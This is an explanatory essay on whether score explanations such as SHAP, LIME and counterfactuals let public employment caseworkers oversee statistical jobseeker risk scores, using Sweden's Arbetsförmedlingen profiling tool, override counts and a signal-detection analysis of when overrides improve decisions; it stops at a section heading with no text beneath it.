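# Whether Explanations Let Caseworkers Oversee Algorithmic Risk Scores

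## Jobseeker risk scores and the caseworker's decision

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people, advises them and assigns them to support such as coaching, training or a subsidised job. Many of these agencies use a statistical model to give each person who registers a risk score, which estimates how likely they are to stay unemployed for long. The agency uses the score to decide whom to help first and how much help to give. A caseworker, the employee who meets the jobseeker, usually makes the final decision. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) reports that the practice began in the United States in the 1990s and has since spread to roughly a third of OECD countries.

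### Why employment services predict unemployment

Many people who lose a job soon find another through their own contacts or by answering advertisements, with little help from the state, but others stay unemployed for a long time. *Insatser som leder till jobb* (2026), a research summary by Sweden's employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, names four groups at higher risk of long unemployment: people born outside Europe, people with little schooling, people over 55, and people whose disability limits their capacity to work. It also notes that individuals differ a great deal in their chances of finding work, so belonging to one of these groups is a poor guide to a particular person's chances.

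Long-term unemployment, which usually means more than a year without work, brings poverty and worse physical and mental health, and it costs welfare and health systems a good deal (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*). An agency that waits a year to see who needs help therefore acts too late. Helping everybody immediately would be expensive, and training takes up time that a person could spend looking for work. For this reason, Arbetsförmedlingen advises against training for people who could find a job soon, and advises starting it as early as possible for people who could not. To follow this advice, somebody has to forecast, on or near the first day, how soon each person could find a job.

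Sorting jobseekers into groups based on such a forecast is called profiling. Junquera and Kern (2025), in *From rules to forests*, describe three ways to do it, which differ in how much they leave to the caseworker's judgment.

- In caseworker-based profiling, each caseworker judges the jobseeker by their own lights. Everyone has a model of who will struggle, but it stays in their head and nobody can test it.
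- In rule-based profiling, all caseworkers share one set of rules, and officials or politicians choose the weights. Catalonia's service adds up points for skills, experience and the state of the local labour market into an employability number between 0 and 139, and a separate decision tree picks the jobseeker's first programme.
- In statistical profiling, all caseworkers again share one model, but the weights come from records of what happened to earlier jobseekers.

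In the shared versions, caseworkers sometimes override the algorithm. In Catalonia, they changed the decision tree's group assignment in 20% of cases, according to a 2017 analysis that Junquera and Kern cite.

Statistical models tend to forecast long-term unemployment better than simple rules or caseworkers do. Junquera and Kern put the accuracy of the models in five European countries between 61% and 85%, against 58% for a simple rule that Belgium used. They also cite two studies in which caseworkers' own classifications identified far fewer of the people who became long-term unemployed. But accuracy figures from different countries are hard to compare. In the German records that Bach and colleagues analysed, only 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been right about 85% of the time while identifying none of the long-term unemployed.

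Bach and colleagues treat forecasting and deciding as separate steps. A model estimates the risk, and the agency then needs a rule for what to do at each level of risk. Most countries seem to direct support to the people at highest risk. An agency could instead favour the people who would gain most from a programme, who may not be the same people. Because a risk score estimates what will happen to someone rather than what would help them, a caseworker may have a good reason to depart even from an accurate score.

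### One case through the Swedish tool

Sweden has scored jobseekers for over a decade. From January 2012, caseworkers had to use an early profiling tool whenever they registered a jobseeker (Assadi and Lundin 2014, *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken*). *En profilfråga* (Assadi) found that caseworkers usually followed their own view when the tool's result conflicted with it.

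A new tool came into use in March 2020, alongside a reorganisation that handed job coaching to private firms. The main task left to the agency's caseworkers was to judge who should get which kind of support. Rambjer, an economist at Uppsala University, reconstructed how the tool worked from internal documents and staff interviews, and studied about 130,000 decisions from 2022.

Suppose a shop assistant loses her job in February of that year. She registers online on her first day without work, as she must if she wants unemployment insurance. She enters her age, gender, country of birth, education and any disability, then the occupation she wants, her experience in it and the hours she can work. She also picks a time for a remote meeting, but not the caseworker, who may be anywhere in the country.

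The tool combines her answers with the agency's own records, such as how many days she has spent in its programmes over the past ten years. It also uses statistics on her zip code, including the local unemployment rate, the median income and the share of residents with non-European citizenship. The model has 26 inputs in total. It estimates the probability that she will have full-time work within six months and the probability that she will have part-time work, and adds the two to give a score between 0 and 1. A high score means good prospects, the opposite of an ordinary risk score. Rambjer warns against reading the score as a probability, because it is the sum of two probabilities.

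If the shop assistant scores 0.35, she is above the agency's cutoff, which is 0.2 in her first months of unemployment. The agency's system therefore recommends independent search, meaning she looks for work mostly on her own, with digital tools. If she had scored below 0.2, the recommendation would have been intensive support, which covers vocational training, language courses or a closer assessment at a local office. The third category, job search assistance from a private coaching firm, became available only after 250 days of unemployment under the rules in force until 7 September 2022, and after 180 days from then on. Under the later rules, the cutoff also rose the longer a person was unemployed. If the shop assistant is still looking in the autumn, the cutoff may have risen above 0.35, which would change her recommendation to job search assistance even if her score stayed the same.

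Half of the profilings in Rambjer's data took place within 13 days of the start of unemployment, and almost 95% of decisions fell within the first 180 days, when the flat cutoff applied. The agency assigned some people close to a cutoff to a category at random so that researchers could evaluate the coaching programme. In those cases, no explanation of the score could have accounted for the recommendation.

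The meeting follows within two weeks. The caseworker sees only the category, not the score, so a jobseeker at 0.21 and one at 0.95 are both simply marked for independent search. The caseworker also learns about the jobseeker from the conversation, which includes standard questions about her Swedish, her health, obstacles to commuting and whether she expects to find work within three months. If she disagrees with the plan, the caseworker must hear her out.

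If a recommendation seems wrong, the caseworker can correct any outdated or mistaken inputs and rerun the model. This changed the recommendation in 5% of the first profilings at a meeting. The caseworker can also leave the inputs alone and override the model, which means making a decision that departs from the score or from the recommendation based on it. In 2022 the agency restricted some overrides. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the recommendation. The agency strongly advised against moving someone out of it and required a written reason. Caseworkers could make other overrides without restriction.

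The override rate is the share of all cases in which the caseworker overrides. Rambjer's counts for 2022 look like this, with the last column worked out from them:

| Recommendation | Decision: independent search | Decision: job search assistance | Decision: intensive support | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 | 9% |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 | 68% |
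| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 | 74% |

The override rate is about 13.5% if one counts only switches between independent search and a programme of either kind. Caseworkers mostly followed the tool when it recommended independent search and mostly went against it when it recommended a programme, including the programme recommendation they were strongly advised not to override. The bottom row is less certain because the agency kept no single record of the final decision. Rambjer had to infer it, so someone due for intensive support whose programme started more than three months later could count as an override.

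An override rate does not show whether caseworkers overrode the right cases (Rambjer estimates that their overrides did slight harm on balance) or why they agreed with the tool in the rest. They may have agreed because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when available information contradicts it. The tool recommended independent search for 107,865 people who then got it. Some of their caseworkers will have weighed the case and agreed, and others may have accepted the recommendation without doing so, but the counts do not distinguish between them.

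### How often the tool was right

Rambjer reports that, by the agency's own figures, the 2022 model classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The model therefore made about a quarter fewer errors than chance, but still misclassified roughly one person in three.

The data were part of the problem. The developers could use only one of the agency's databases and could not verify what jobseekers had entered about themselves. Because the model had little information about individuals, it relied heavily on the zip-code statistics, which made it poor at distinguishing between people from the same neighbourhood.

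The outcome data were worse. When staff checked case files by hand, 20 to 25% contained notes that the person had found work or begun full-time studies, but the registry that supplied the training data had recorded none of this. The model therefore treated many successful jobseekers as failures. If these gaps are more common in some groups, those groups' scores will be too low, and no caseworker could discover this by talking to one jobseeker. A mistyped occupation is easier to fix because the jobseeker can correct it in a minute.

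The agency, however, regards the accuracy figure as conservative. Some people with low scores found work because they got help, and the figure counts them as errors. This reasoning holds if the programmes did help people find work.

In April 2023 the agency replaced the model. The new model uses data on everyone registered as unemployed, not just new registrants, and takes the length of unemployment as an input instead of handling it through the cutoffs. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, while the accuracy expected by chance stayed at 57%. The recommendation now comes with a ranked list of the features that mattered most for the prediction, and caseworkers can now override it in any direction without asking a committee.

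This "statistical assessment tool" now guides entry to the programme Rusta och matcha (Prepare and match). It sorts people into those too close to the labour market for the programme, those suited to it, and those who need a deeper investigation. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* lists 16 kinds of data used to produce the result. They still include gender, age, country of birth and disability. They also include municipality, but no longer include zip-code statistics.

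Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, is also investigating the tool. It announced the review on 5 November 2026 after tips and press reports, according to Lund's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (2026). Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reports that IMY wants to establish whether the tool is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it amounts to automated decision-making, and whether jobseekers have learned how the agency uses their data. IMY planned to start on 24 November with a day-long meeting at the agency.

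Kollega relays claims in the newspaper Aftonbladet that the tool is inaccurate, that caseworkers do not know how it works and that jobseekers may not learn that it has profiled them. The last claim seems to conflict with Rambjer's account of 2022, in which the agency told jobseekers about the profiling when they registered. The model is wrong about one person in four, so whether it counts as inaccurate depends on how much accuracy one expects.

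### From explanation to oversight

A tool can be used to automate decisions in practice even when a caseworker signs off on every case. This happens when the caseworker cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, or has no time to try.

Agencies and developers often offer explanations as the remedy. An explanation is information, shown with a score, about why the model produced that score, such as the ranked list in the current Swedish tool. Suppose the list puts the shop assistant's municipality at the top, and she tells the caseworker she is moving to Stockholm next month. Without the list, the caseworker might not have had a reason to distrust the result.

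It is also possible that the list mostly reassures people. A recommendation with reasons attached looks more considered than a bare one, to caseworkers and courts as much as to the public, whether or not anyone catches more errors because of it. Making a system acceptable in this way is legitimation, and it can succeed where oversight fails. So does an explanation let caseworkers oversee a risk score, or does it mainly make the score easier to accept? The argument that it gives them real oversight needs four premises:

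1. The explanation carries information that bears on whether this score is wrong.
2. The caseworker is willing and free to depart from the score.
3. The explanation makes departures likelier when the score is wrong than when it is right.
4. The departures add up to better decisions.

Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. Suppose a caseworker reads the list, grows sceptical of the tool in general, and overrides good and bad recommendations alike. The second premise then holds, but the third does not. A caseworker who reliably spots the bad recommendations may still send people to programmes that don't help them.

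## What makes oversight of a score meaningful

Testing the four premises requires a definition of meaningful oversight. Oversight of a risk score is meaningful when a person can recognise wrong scores, has the power and time to depart from them, and does so in a way that leads to better decisions than the agency would make by following every score.

Published definitions tend to focus on either the results of oversight or the abilities of the person doing it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm from the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest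 for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the person and treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. The definition above includes both results and abilities, because careless caseworkers can get good results by luck, and being capable doesn't help if they never get the chance to act.

Gaube and colleagues also describe a stricter goal, synergy, in which the person and the system together outperform either one alone. Improving on the score is a weaker goal, because a caseworker who does so might still have done better without the score. When the model forecasts better than caseworkers do on their own, the two goals are the same.

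### Presence, authority and override rates

Including a person in the process is easy, but it is weak evidence of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers a decision effectively automated if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to classify people as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision but often followed the tool, though that alone does not prove they deferred to it.

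People can have formal authority to override a score without using it. According to EDPS, operators fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be correct, and they feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on complex data. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that exist only in appearance, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An override that a supervisor routinely reverses would be another example.

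A high override rate shows that caseworkers use their authority, but not that they use it on the right cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the extreme case of a checker who faces no penalty for false alarms and catches every error by rejecting everything. The same problem affects much of the experimental research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Eight measured how often people agreed with the advice, and eight measured how often people switched to it. Neither measure shows whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice.

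### Four conditions on the caseworker

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, if they know about both the risk and the action, if they are able to carry the action out, and if they want to. This gives four conditions:

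- **Causal power** is the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The Swedish caseworkers of 2022 had more of it in some directions than in others, since only some overrides needed a committee's approval.
- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. A caseworker needs some idea of where the model tends to go wrong, what they can do about it and what would follow if they did. They do not need to know everything.
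- **Self-control** is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so dull that a normal person's attention drifts.
- **Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role. A caseworker who wants to get through the day's list, or who dislikes a certain group of jobseekers, may have the other three and still oversee badly.

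They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. So an agency cannot fairly blame a caseworker for a bad score if the caseworker could not recognise it or had no power to change the decision. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

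Sterz and colleagues list factors that support or hinder each condition. In their list, measures that make a system understandable support only epistemic access. An explanation such as a ranked list of features does not directly affect the committee, the crowded diary or the caseworker's motives. Training could improve all four conditions, while time pressure can damage both epistemic access and causal power. A duty to justify decisions may make people more careful, but someone who has to file a report after each override may let a bad score stand because they cannot put their doubt into words.

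The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants with one. This suggests that restricting overrides could also weaken a caseworker's sense of understanding the case, though the result concerns participants' feelings rather than their measured knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, though designers may be unable to stop someone with conflicting interests.

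The weak spot in this account is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that effectiveness comes in degrees and that they don't specify how much is enough. A caseworker may know a good deal about a jobseeker and about the model, and still know too little to improve on the score. To find out, one has to count how often the caseworker's judgments are more accurate than the score.

### Telling wrong scores from right ones

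Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of detecting errors. They apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the score. Each case gives the caseworker some evidence, usually weak, that the score is wrong, and the caseworker overrides the score when that evidence passes a threshold.

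Two numbers describe what happens. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong scores that the caseworker overrides. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct scores that the caseworker overrides. From these one can work out two quantities that an override rate mixes together:

- Sensitivity is how well the caseworker tells wrong scores from correct ones. The usual measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. If H and F are equal, d′ is zero.
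- Response bias is how readily the caseworker overrides at a given strength of evidence. The usual measure is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A high c means that the caseworker demands a lot of evidence.

A memo urging staff to be more critical of the tool would probably lower c, their threshold for overriding a score, without changing d′, their ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones. Staff would then override more scores, both wrong and correct. An explanation must raise d′ to satisfy the third premise.

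Gaube and colleagues break sensitivity into three steps: the relevant information has to be available, the person has to notice it, and the person has to interpret it correctly. For the caseworker to take the shop assistant's planned move to Stockholm into account, the move has to come up in the meeting, and the caseworker has to connect it with the municipality the model used and know whether Stockholm would raise or lower the shop assistant's chances. An explanation might help with the second step but do little for the others.

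*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that bias is worth measuring separately from accuracy, because two groups can be equally accurate and still make different kinds of mistakes. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some unaided and some with AI help that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they declared a theme present. The estimated shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. The result does not carry over directly to caseworkers, because participants were trying to detect a theme, not an error by the AI.

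### A thousand scores

The Swedish agency reported 68% accuracy for its 2022 model. At that rate, the scores for 1,000 jobseekers would be right in 680 cases and wrong in 320. For simplicity, this example assumes only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong score always produces the right decision and overriding a correct score always produces the wrong one.

If the caseworkers override 6 times, they correct at most 6 of the 320 errors (1.9%) and leave at least 314, however good their judgement is and however clear the explanation was.

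Now suppose the caseworkers override 135 times, about the Swedish rate, and that 54 of these overrides are right. The 54 is an assumption. They then override 54 of the 320 wrong scores, a hit rate of 16.9%, and 81 of the 680 correct scores, a false alarm rate of 11.9%. They can detect errors to some extent, since they are more likely to override a wrong score than a correct one. But accuracy still falls from 68% to 65.3%, because they fix 54 decisions and spoil 81.

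The reason is that there are more than twice as many correct scores to spoil as wrong ones to fix. Write p for the score's accuracy and N for the number of cases. Overrides fix H × (1 − p) × N decisions and spoil F × p × N. They do more good than harm when the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

**H / F > p / (1 − p)**

With p at 0.68, overrides improve on the score only if the hit rate is more than 2.125 times the false alarm rate. In the example it is only 1.42 times. Equivalently, more than half of the overrides have to be right, and here 40% are. Picking cases at random would have got 32% right, so the caseworkers do better than chance but are still less accurate than the score alone.

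| Overrides per 1,000 cases | Of these, right | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 68.0% |
| 6 | 6 (the most possible) | 1.9% | 0% | 68.6% |
| 135, at random | about 43 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 63.1% |
| 135 | 54 (assumed) | 16.9% | 11.9% | 65.3% |
| 135 | 68 | 21.3% | 9.9% | 68.1% |
| 1,000 | 320 | 100% | 100% | 32.0% |

The condition is harder to meet when the model is more accurate. The Swedish model from 2023 was 74.9% accurate, which means the ratio has to exceed about 3. At 85% accuracy, it has to exceed 5.7. If an agency improves its model and changes nothing else, overrides that used to help may start to do harm.

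Something similar seems to happen in experiments. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, with tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In about 13 of every 100 cases, people had the right answer and the AI did not, and they kept their answer 80% of the time. In about 21 of every 100, the AI was right and they were not, and they kept their answer 66% of the time. If people never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, they made about 10 good departures from the advice and 14 bad ones per 100 cases. The hit rate is then about 2.5 times the false alarm rate, below the 3.3 needed to break even. (Berger and colleagues use "hit" for following correct advice, so their rates look different.) People with advice were more accurate than people without it, but on these figures they would have done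 better by always accepting it.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in an employment service some may be worse than others. If the benefit of correcting an error is twice the harm of spoiling a correct decision, the required ratio halves to about 1.06, and the 135 overrides in the example become worthwhile. The benefit might be that large if the errors the overrides fix would have left people without help for a year, while the errors they introduce put people on a short course they did not need. Someone at the agency has to set these values, because they cannot be derived from the data.

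The condition also applies to overrides as a group, but a caseworker decides one case at a time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for single cases. If the stakes are equal, one should flag an error only when the evidence is at least p / (1 − p) times as likely if the score is wrong as if it is right, where p is the probability that the score is right. Suppose a caseworker makes 60 well-founded overrides, 45 of them right, and another 20 on a hunch, 7 of them right. The 80 overrides together still improve on the score, because 52 are right, but the caseworker would have done better without the hunches.

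The caseworkers in the 1,000-case example have a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.22. Under the standard model, in which the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, this rule implies that people with so little sensitivity should override fewer than one case in a thousand. To break even on 135 overrides, they would need a d′ of about 0.48.

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice less when it would help them most. He concludes that decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to defer. But a single figure for sensitivity averages over very different cases. If a jobseeker with a low score brings a signed contract for a job that starts on Monday, the evidence far exceeds any reasonable threshold for overriding the score, and a commitment to defer would require the caseworker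 to ignore it. The case for deference is much stronger when the caseworker has only an impression from a half-hour call.

### Three hard cases

If a caseworker agrees with every score and every score happens to be correct, she never improves a decision, but her oversight does not seem to fail for that reason. It depends on whether she would have departed from a wrong score, so the definition has to apply to the whole range of cases the system produces, not just the ones she happened to get. Her record cannot show what she would have done with a wrong score. Raees and Papangelis describe one common way of scoring experiments that counts such agreement as appropriate reliance, and a newer one that leaves it out because the person and the AI may simply have held the same view. Leaving it out seems right here, and an agency that wants to know more has to give her test cases with known errors.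 A long run of correct scores is also unlikely. If a score is right 68% of the time, five correct scores in a row come up about 15% of the time, and twenty in a row about once in 2,200 tries.

A caseworker who often overrides the score at random has causal power, but his hit rate equals his false alarm rate, so with the Swedish score he makes decisions worse. If the score were right only 40% of the time, p / (1 − p) would be below 1 and his random overrides would raise accuracy. He would then meet the net-gain condition without recognising a single error, so the definition requires recognition as well as improvement. Luck can also make random overrides look like skill in a small sample. Of 100 caseworkers who each override 20 random cases, about 3 will be right more than half the time, even with the 68% score.

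The last caseworker spots errors well but has no time to act on them, perhaps because an override needs a written justification and her next meeting starts in four minutes. The agency's records show her catching almost none of these errors, so they don't distinguish her from a colleague who never reads the file. This is not meaningful oversight under the definition, and on Sterz and colleagues' account the fault lies in her situation rather than in her. A better explanation of the score would not help her, but a shorter form or more time per case might.

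### When is a score wrong?

All these counts depend on sorting scores into right and wrong, which nobody can do on the day of the meeting because the outcome is months away. The decision may also change the outcome, which is why the Swedish agency regards its accuracy figure as conservative. If a jobseeker with a low score finds work only because of intensive support, the raw records will make it look as if the caseworker who followed the score missed an error, although both were right. It is also hard to refute a forecast with one person's outcome, since about three in ten people given a 30% chance of work should find it.

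The caseworker doesn't know the outcome when reviewing the score, but this is the lesser problem. They only have to judge whether the evidence points to an error, and the agency can calculate hit rates later. Some errors, such as a wrong occupation in the file, can be checked immediately.

A more serious problem is that the decision affects the outcome, and the agency can deal with this only by saying what the score is meant to forecast. It could count a score as wrong if it put someone on the wrong side of the cutoff, judged by what would have happened without extra support. Nobody can observe this for a person who got support, but an agency can estimate it for groups if it assigns some people at random, as the Swedish service did near its cutoffs. The hit rate is then an estimate for many similar cases, so it would be unfair to hold it against a caseworker in any single case.

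Oversight can be judged by whether caseworkers catch wrong forecasts or wrong recommendations. A caseworker may send someone with good prospects on a course because it would get that person a much better job. This is a false alarm if the standard is the forecast, but it may be a hit if the standard is the recommendation. The recommendation is the better standard for overseeing decisions, but using it requires knowing what the course achieves, which is harder to find out than whether someone got a job.

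Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, and note that one must first choose a standard of fairness. A score that correctly predicts long unemployment, partly from the person's country of birth, might pass one standard and fail another. The net-gain condition holds under any standard, because it is only arithmetic on cases already sorted into right and wrong. But p, H and F all change with the standard, so the agency has to choose one before it looks at the overrides.

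## What an explanation of a score tells a caseworker

The argument from explanation to oversight starts with the premise that an explanation carries information that bears on whether this score is wrong. Scores go wrong in different ways, and an explanation that exposes one kind of error may do nothing for another. Four kinds matter to a caseworker:

- The input data are wrong. The shop assistant's file lists her as a warehouse worker, say.
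- The model lacks a relevant circumstance. A former colleague has promised her a job from May, and the model has no input for promises.
- A pattern that holds for most people does not fit this person. Frequent job changes may usually predict a long search, but someone who works at ski resorts in winter and campsites in summer changes jobs twice a year without being hard to employ.
- The model has a badly chosen target. It may forecast accurately who will have work within six months when the agency needs to know whom a course would help.

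### Five kinds of explanation

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, separate global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, from local ones, which explain a single prediction. A global explanation may name the inputs, the outcome the model forecasts, the usual effect of each input and how often the forecasts are right. Arbetsförmedlingen's page for jobseekers, *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, is a global explanation with little detail. It lists 19 kinds of information and notes that a long period of registration puts someone further from the labour market, but it gives no weights or cutoffs.

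The other explanations are local:

- A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered this person's score.
- A counterfactual names a change that would alter the result, such as "with Stockholm as her municipality, the category would be independent search".
- A confidence figure gives the probability that the forecast is right. Strictly speaking, it does not explain why the model produced the score, but it bears directly on whether the score is wrong.
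- A plain-language reason links a fact about the person to the decision. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, take an example from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency: a person's sickness benefit falls from a half to a quarter because they have worked 24 hours a week, which is more than half time. The person can check the 24 hours, and can also see that 20 would have left the benefit alone.

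| Explanation | Wrong input data | Missing circumstance | Pattern that does not fit | Badly chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General account | No | Yes, if it lists every input | Partly, if it describes the usual patterns | Yes, if it names the target |
| Feature attribution | Yes, for the inputs it lists | Only by absence | Yes, if it gives the direction of each effect | No |
| Counterfactual | Sometimes, if it involves the wrong input | No | Sometimes, if the effect looks odd | No |
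| Confidence figure | No | No | No | No |
| Plain-language reason | Yes, if it states the recorded facts | Only by absence | Yes | Only if it says what the model forecasts |

A general account can expose errors that are hard to see in any single case. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because it had no information about the more intensive care that hospitals routinely gave them. The developers found the problem by examining explanations of the model. A doctor who saw "asthma" on one patient's list of factors might also have found it, but only if the list showed that asthma had lowered the predicted risk.

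The confidence figure may be the most useful item for deciding whether to override, although its row in the table is the emptiest. It indicates how much evidence a caseworker should require before overriding a score, though it doesn't point to a particular error. Berman and colleagues report that the first version of the Swedish tool was right for 56% of young jobseekers and 81% of jobseekers with disabilities. To break even, overrides need a hit rate about 1.3 times the false alarm rate for young jobseekers and 4.3 times for jobseekers with disabilities. A doubt that justifies an override for a young jobseeker may therefore be far too weak to justify one for a jobseeker with a disability. The caseworkers saw neither these percentages nor the probability for the individual jobseeker.

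Showing caseworkers the estimated probability that a person will find work would help only if the model is well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance find work. Berman and colleagues found no published test of the Swedish model's calibration.

### Shapley values in a model with two inputs

SHAP, the best-known method of feature attribution, is based on a game theory rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference between a person's score and a typical one.

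Suppose a model has only two inputs, age and education, and gives a 58-year-old with little schooling a risk score of 0.55. The score with some of the inputs unknown would be:

| Inputs known | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Age alone | 0.40 |
| Education alone | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.55 |

How much age contributes to the score depends on whether it is added before or after education. Age raises the score by 0.10 (from 0.30 to 0.40) if it is added first, and by 0.20 (from 0.35 to 0.55) if it is added second. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so age gets 0.15. Education adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so it gets 0.10. The two values sum to 0.25, the full increase from 0.30 to 0.55.

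With more inputs the method averages over every possible order. In symbols, if v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S are known and n is the number of inputs, the credit for input i is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]**

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. A model with 26 inputs, like the Swedish one, has about 67 million sets of known inputs, so a common version called KernelSHAP tries only a sample of them.

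The credits account for the model's output, and the only check built into them is that they sum to that output, which they do whether or not the score is correct. If someone typed the jobseeker's age as 58 when she is 38, the method still divides up the mistaken 0.55. If she starts a new job next Monday, her credits stay at 0.15 and 0.10.

The attributions also don't show what causes unemployment. Education's 0.10 does not mean that a diploma would cut her risk by ten points. People with little schooling may also have worse health or live where there are few jobs, and a model without those inputs would attribute some of their effect to education. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes most attributions as measures of association relative to some reference group. Reading them as causes requires further assumptions that people rarely state and that are even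 more rarely true.

A caseworker can also misread the credits as showing how the score would change if an entry were corrected. Suppose jobseekers qualify for support at a risk of 0.42, and the caseworker finds that the education entry is wrong. Subtracting education's 0.10 from the score of 0.55 leaves 0.45, so the jobseeker still seems to qualify. But the model might give 0.40 with the correct entry, because part of age's credit came from the combination of being older and having little schooling. To get a reliable score, the caseworker has to correct the entry and run the model again.

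The starting point of 0.30 also matters, because every credit is relative to it. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) describes a tool that showed child welfare screeners in Colorado how each factor affected a child's risk score. Three earlier reports of abuse could lower the score, since the average child in the database had many more. A screener who saw this might well distrust a model that was working correctly. More than 90% of the screeners found the display useful, and it generally increased their trust in the predictions, but neither result shows whether they could tell which predictions were wrong.

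Treating an input as "unknown" also involves a choice. A model usually cannot run with education left blank, so SHAP fills the gap with other people's values and averages the results. It can draw those values from all jobseekers or only from those who resemble this one on the known inputs, such as other 58-year-olds. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are unrelated, but older people often have less schooling, so here they may differ. Suppose that drawing on other 58-year-olds raised the score for age alone from 0.40 to 0.46 and, for simplicity, changed nothing else. Age would then get 0.18 and education 0.07, even though the jobseeker, the model and the score were the same as before.

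### Faithfulness and disagreement between methods

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced the score. A small decision tree can serve as its own explanation, because anyone can follow the path a case takes through it. A neural network is too complex to follow this way, so an agency that uses one has to rely on a method that simplifies it.

LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes thousands of altered copies of a jobseeker's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most, and presents the weights as the explanation. These weights describe the fitted sum, which may match the model poorly for that jobseeker. LIME also alters the copies at random, so a second run can produce different weights for the same person.

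Different attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey summarise an early comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. Better engineering will not remove all of this disagreement. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and they think it is usually pointless to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each measures something slightly different.

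A newer experiment tested how consistent each method is with itself. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without retraining it, he replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, as an agency might do when tidying its data, and explained the same 120 cases again. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But between 45% and 94% of them, depending on the bands, kept the same predicted class while the credit SHAP gave to age changed by more than it normally does between runs. Some of that change is legitimate, since the model did receive a different age. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same explanation.

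The order of importance, however, barely changed in Patel's test. This is mildly reassuring for caseworkers who see only a ranked list, because the ranking was the steadier part of the explanation. It doesn't contradict the older result, which compared different methods. A list may come out much the same every time and still depend on which method the agency chose.

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on the kind of error. A caseworker can spot a mistyped occupation on any list that displays it, even if the list ranks it third when it should be first. Judging whether a pattern fits the person is harder, because the caseworker has to know which pattern the model used.

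### The Swedish tool's ten factors

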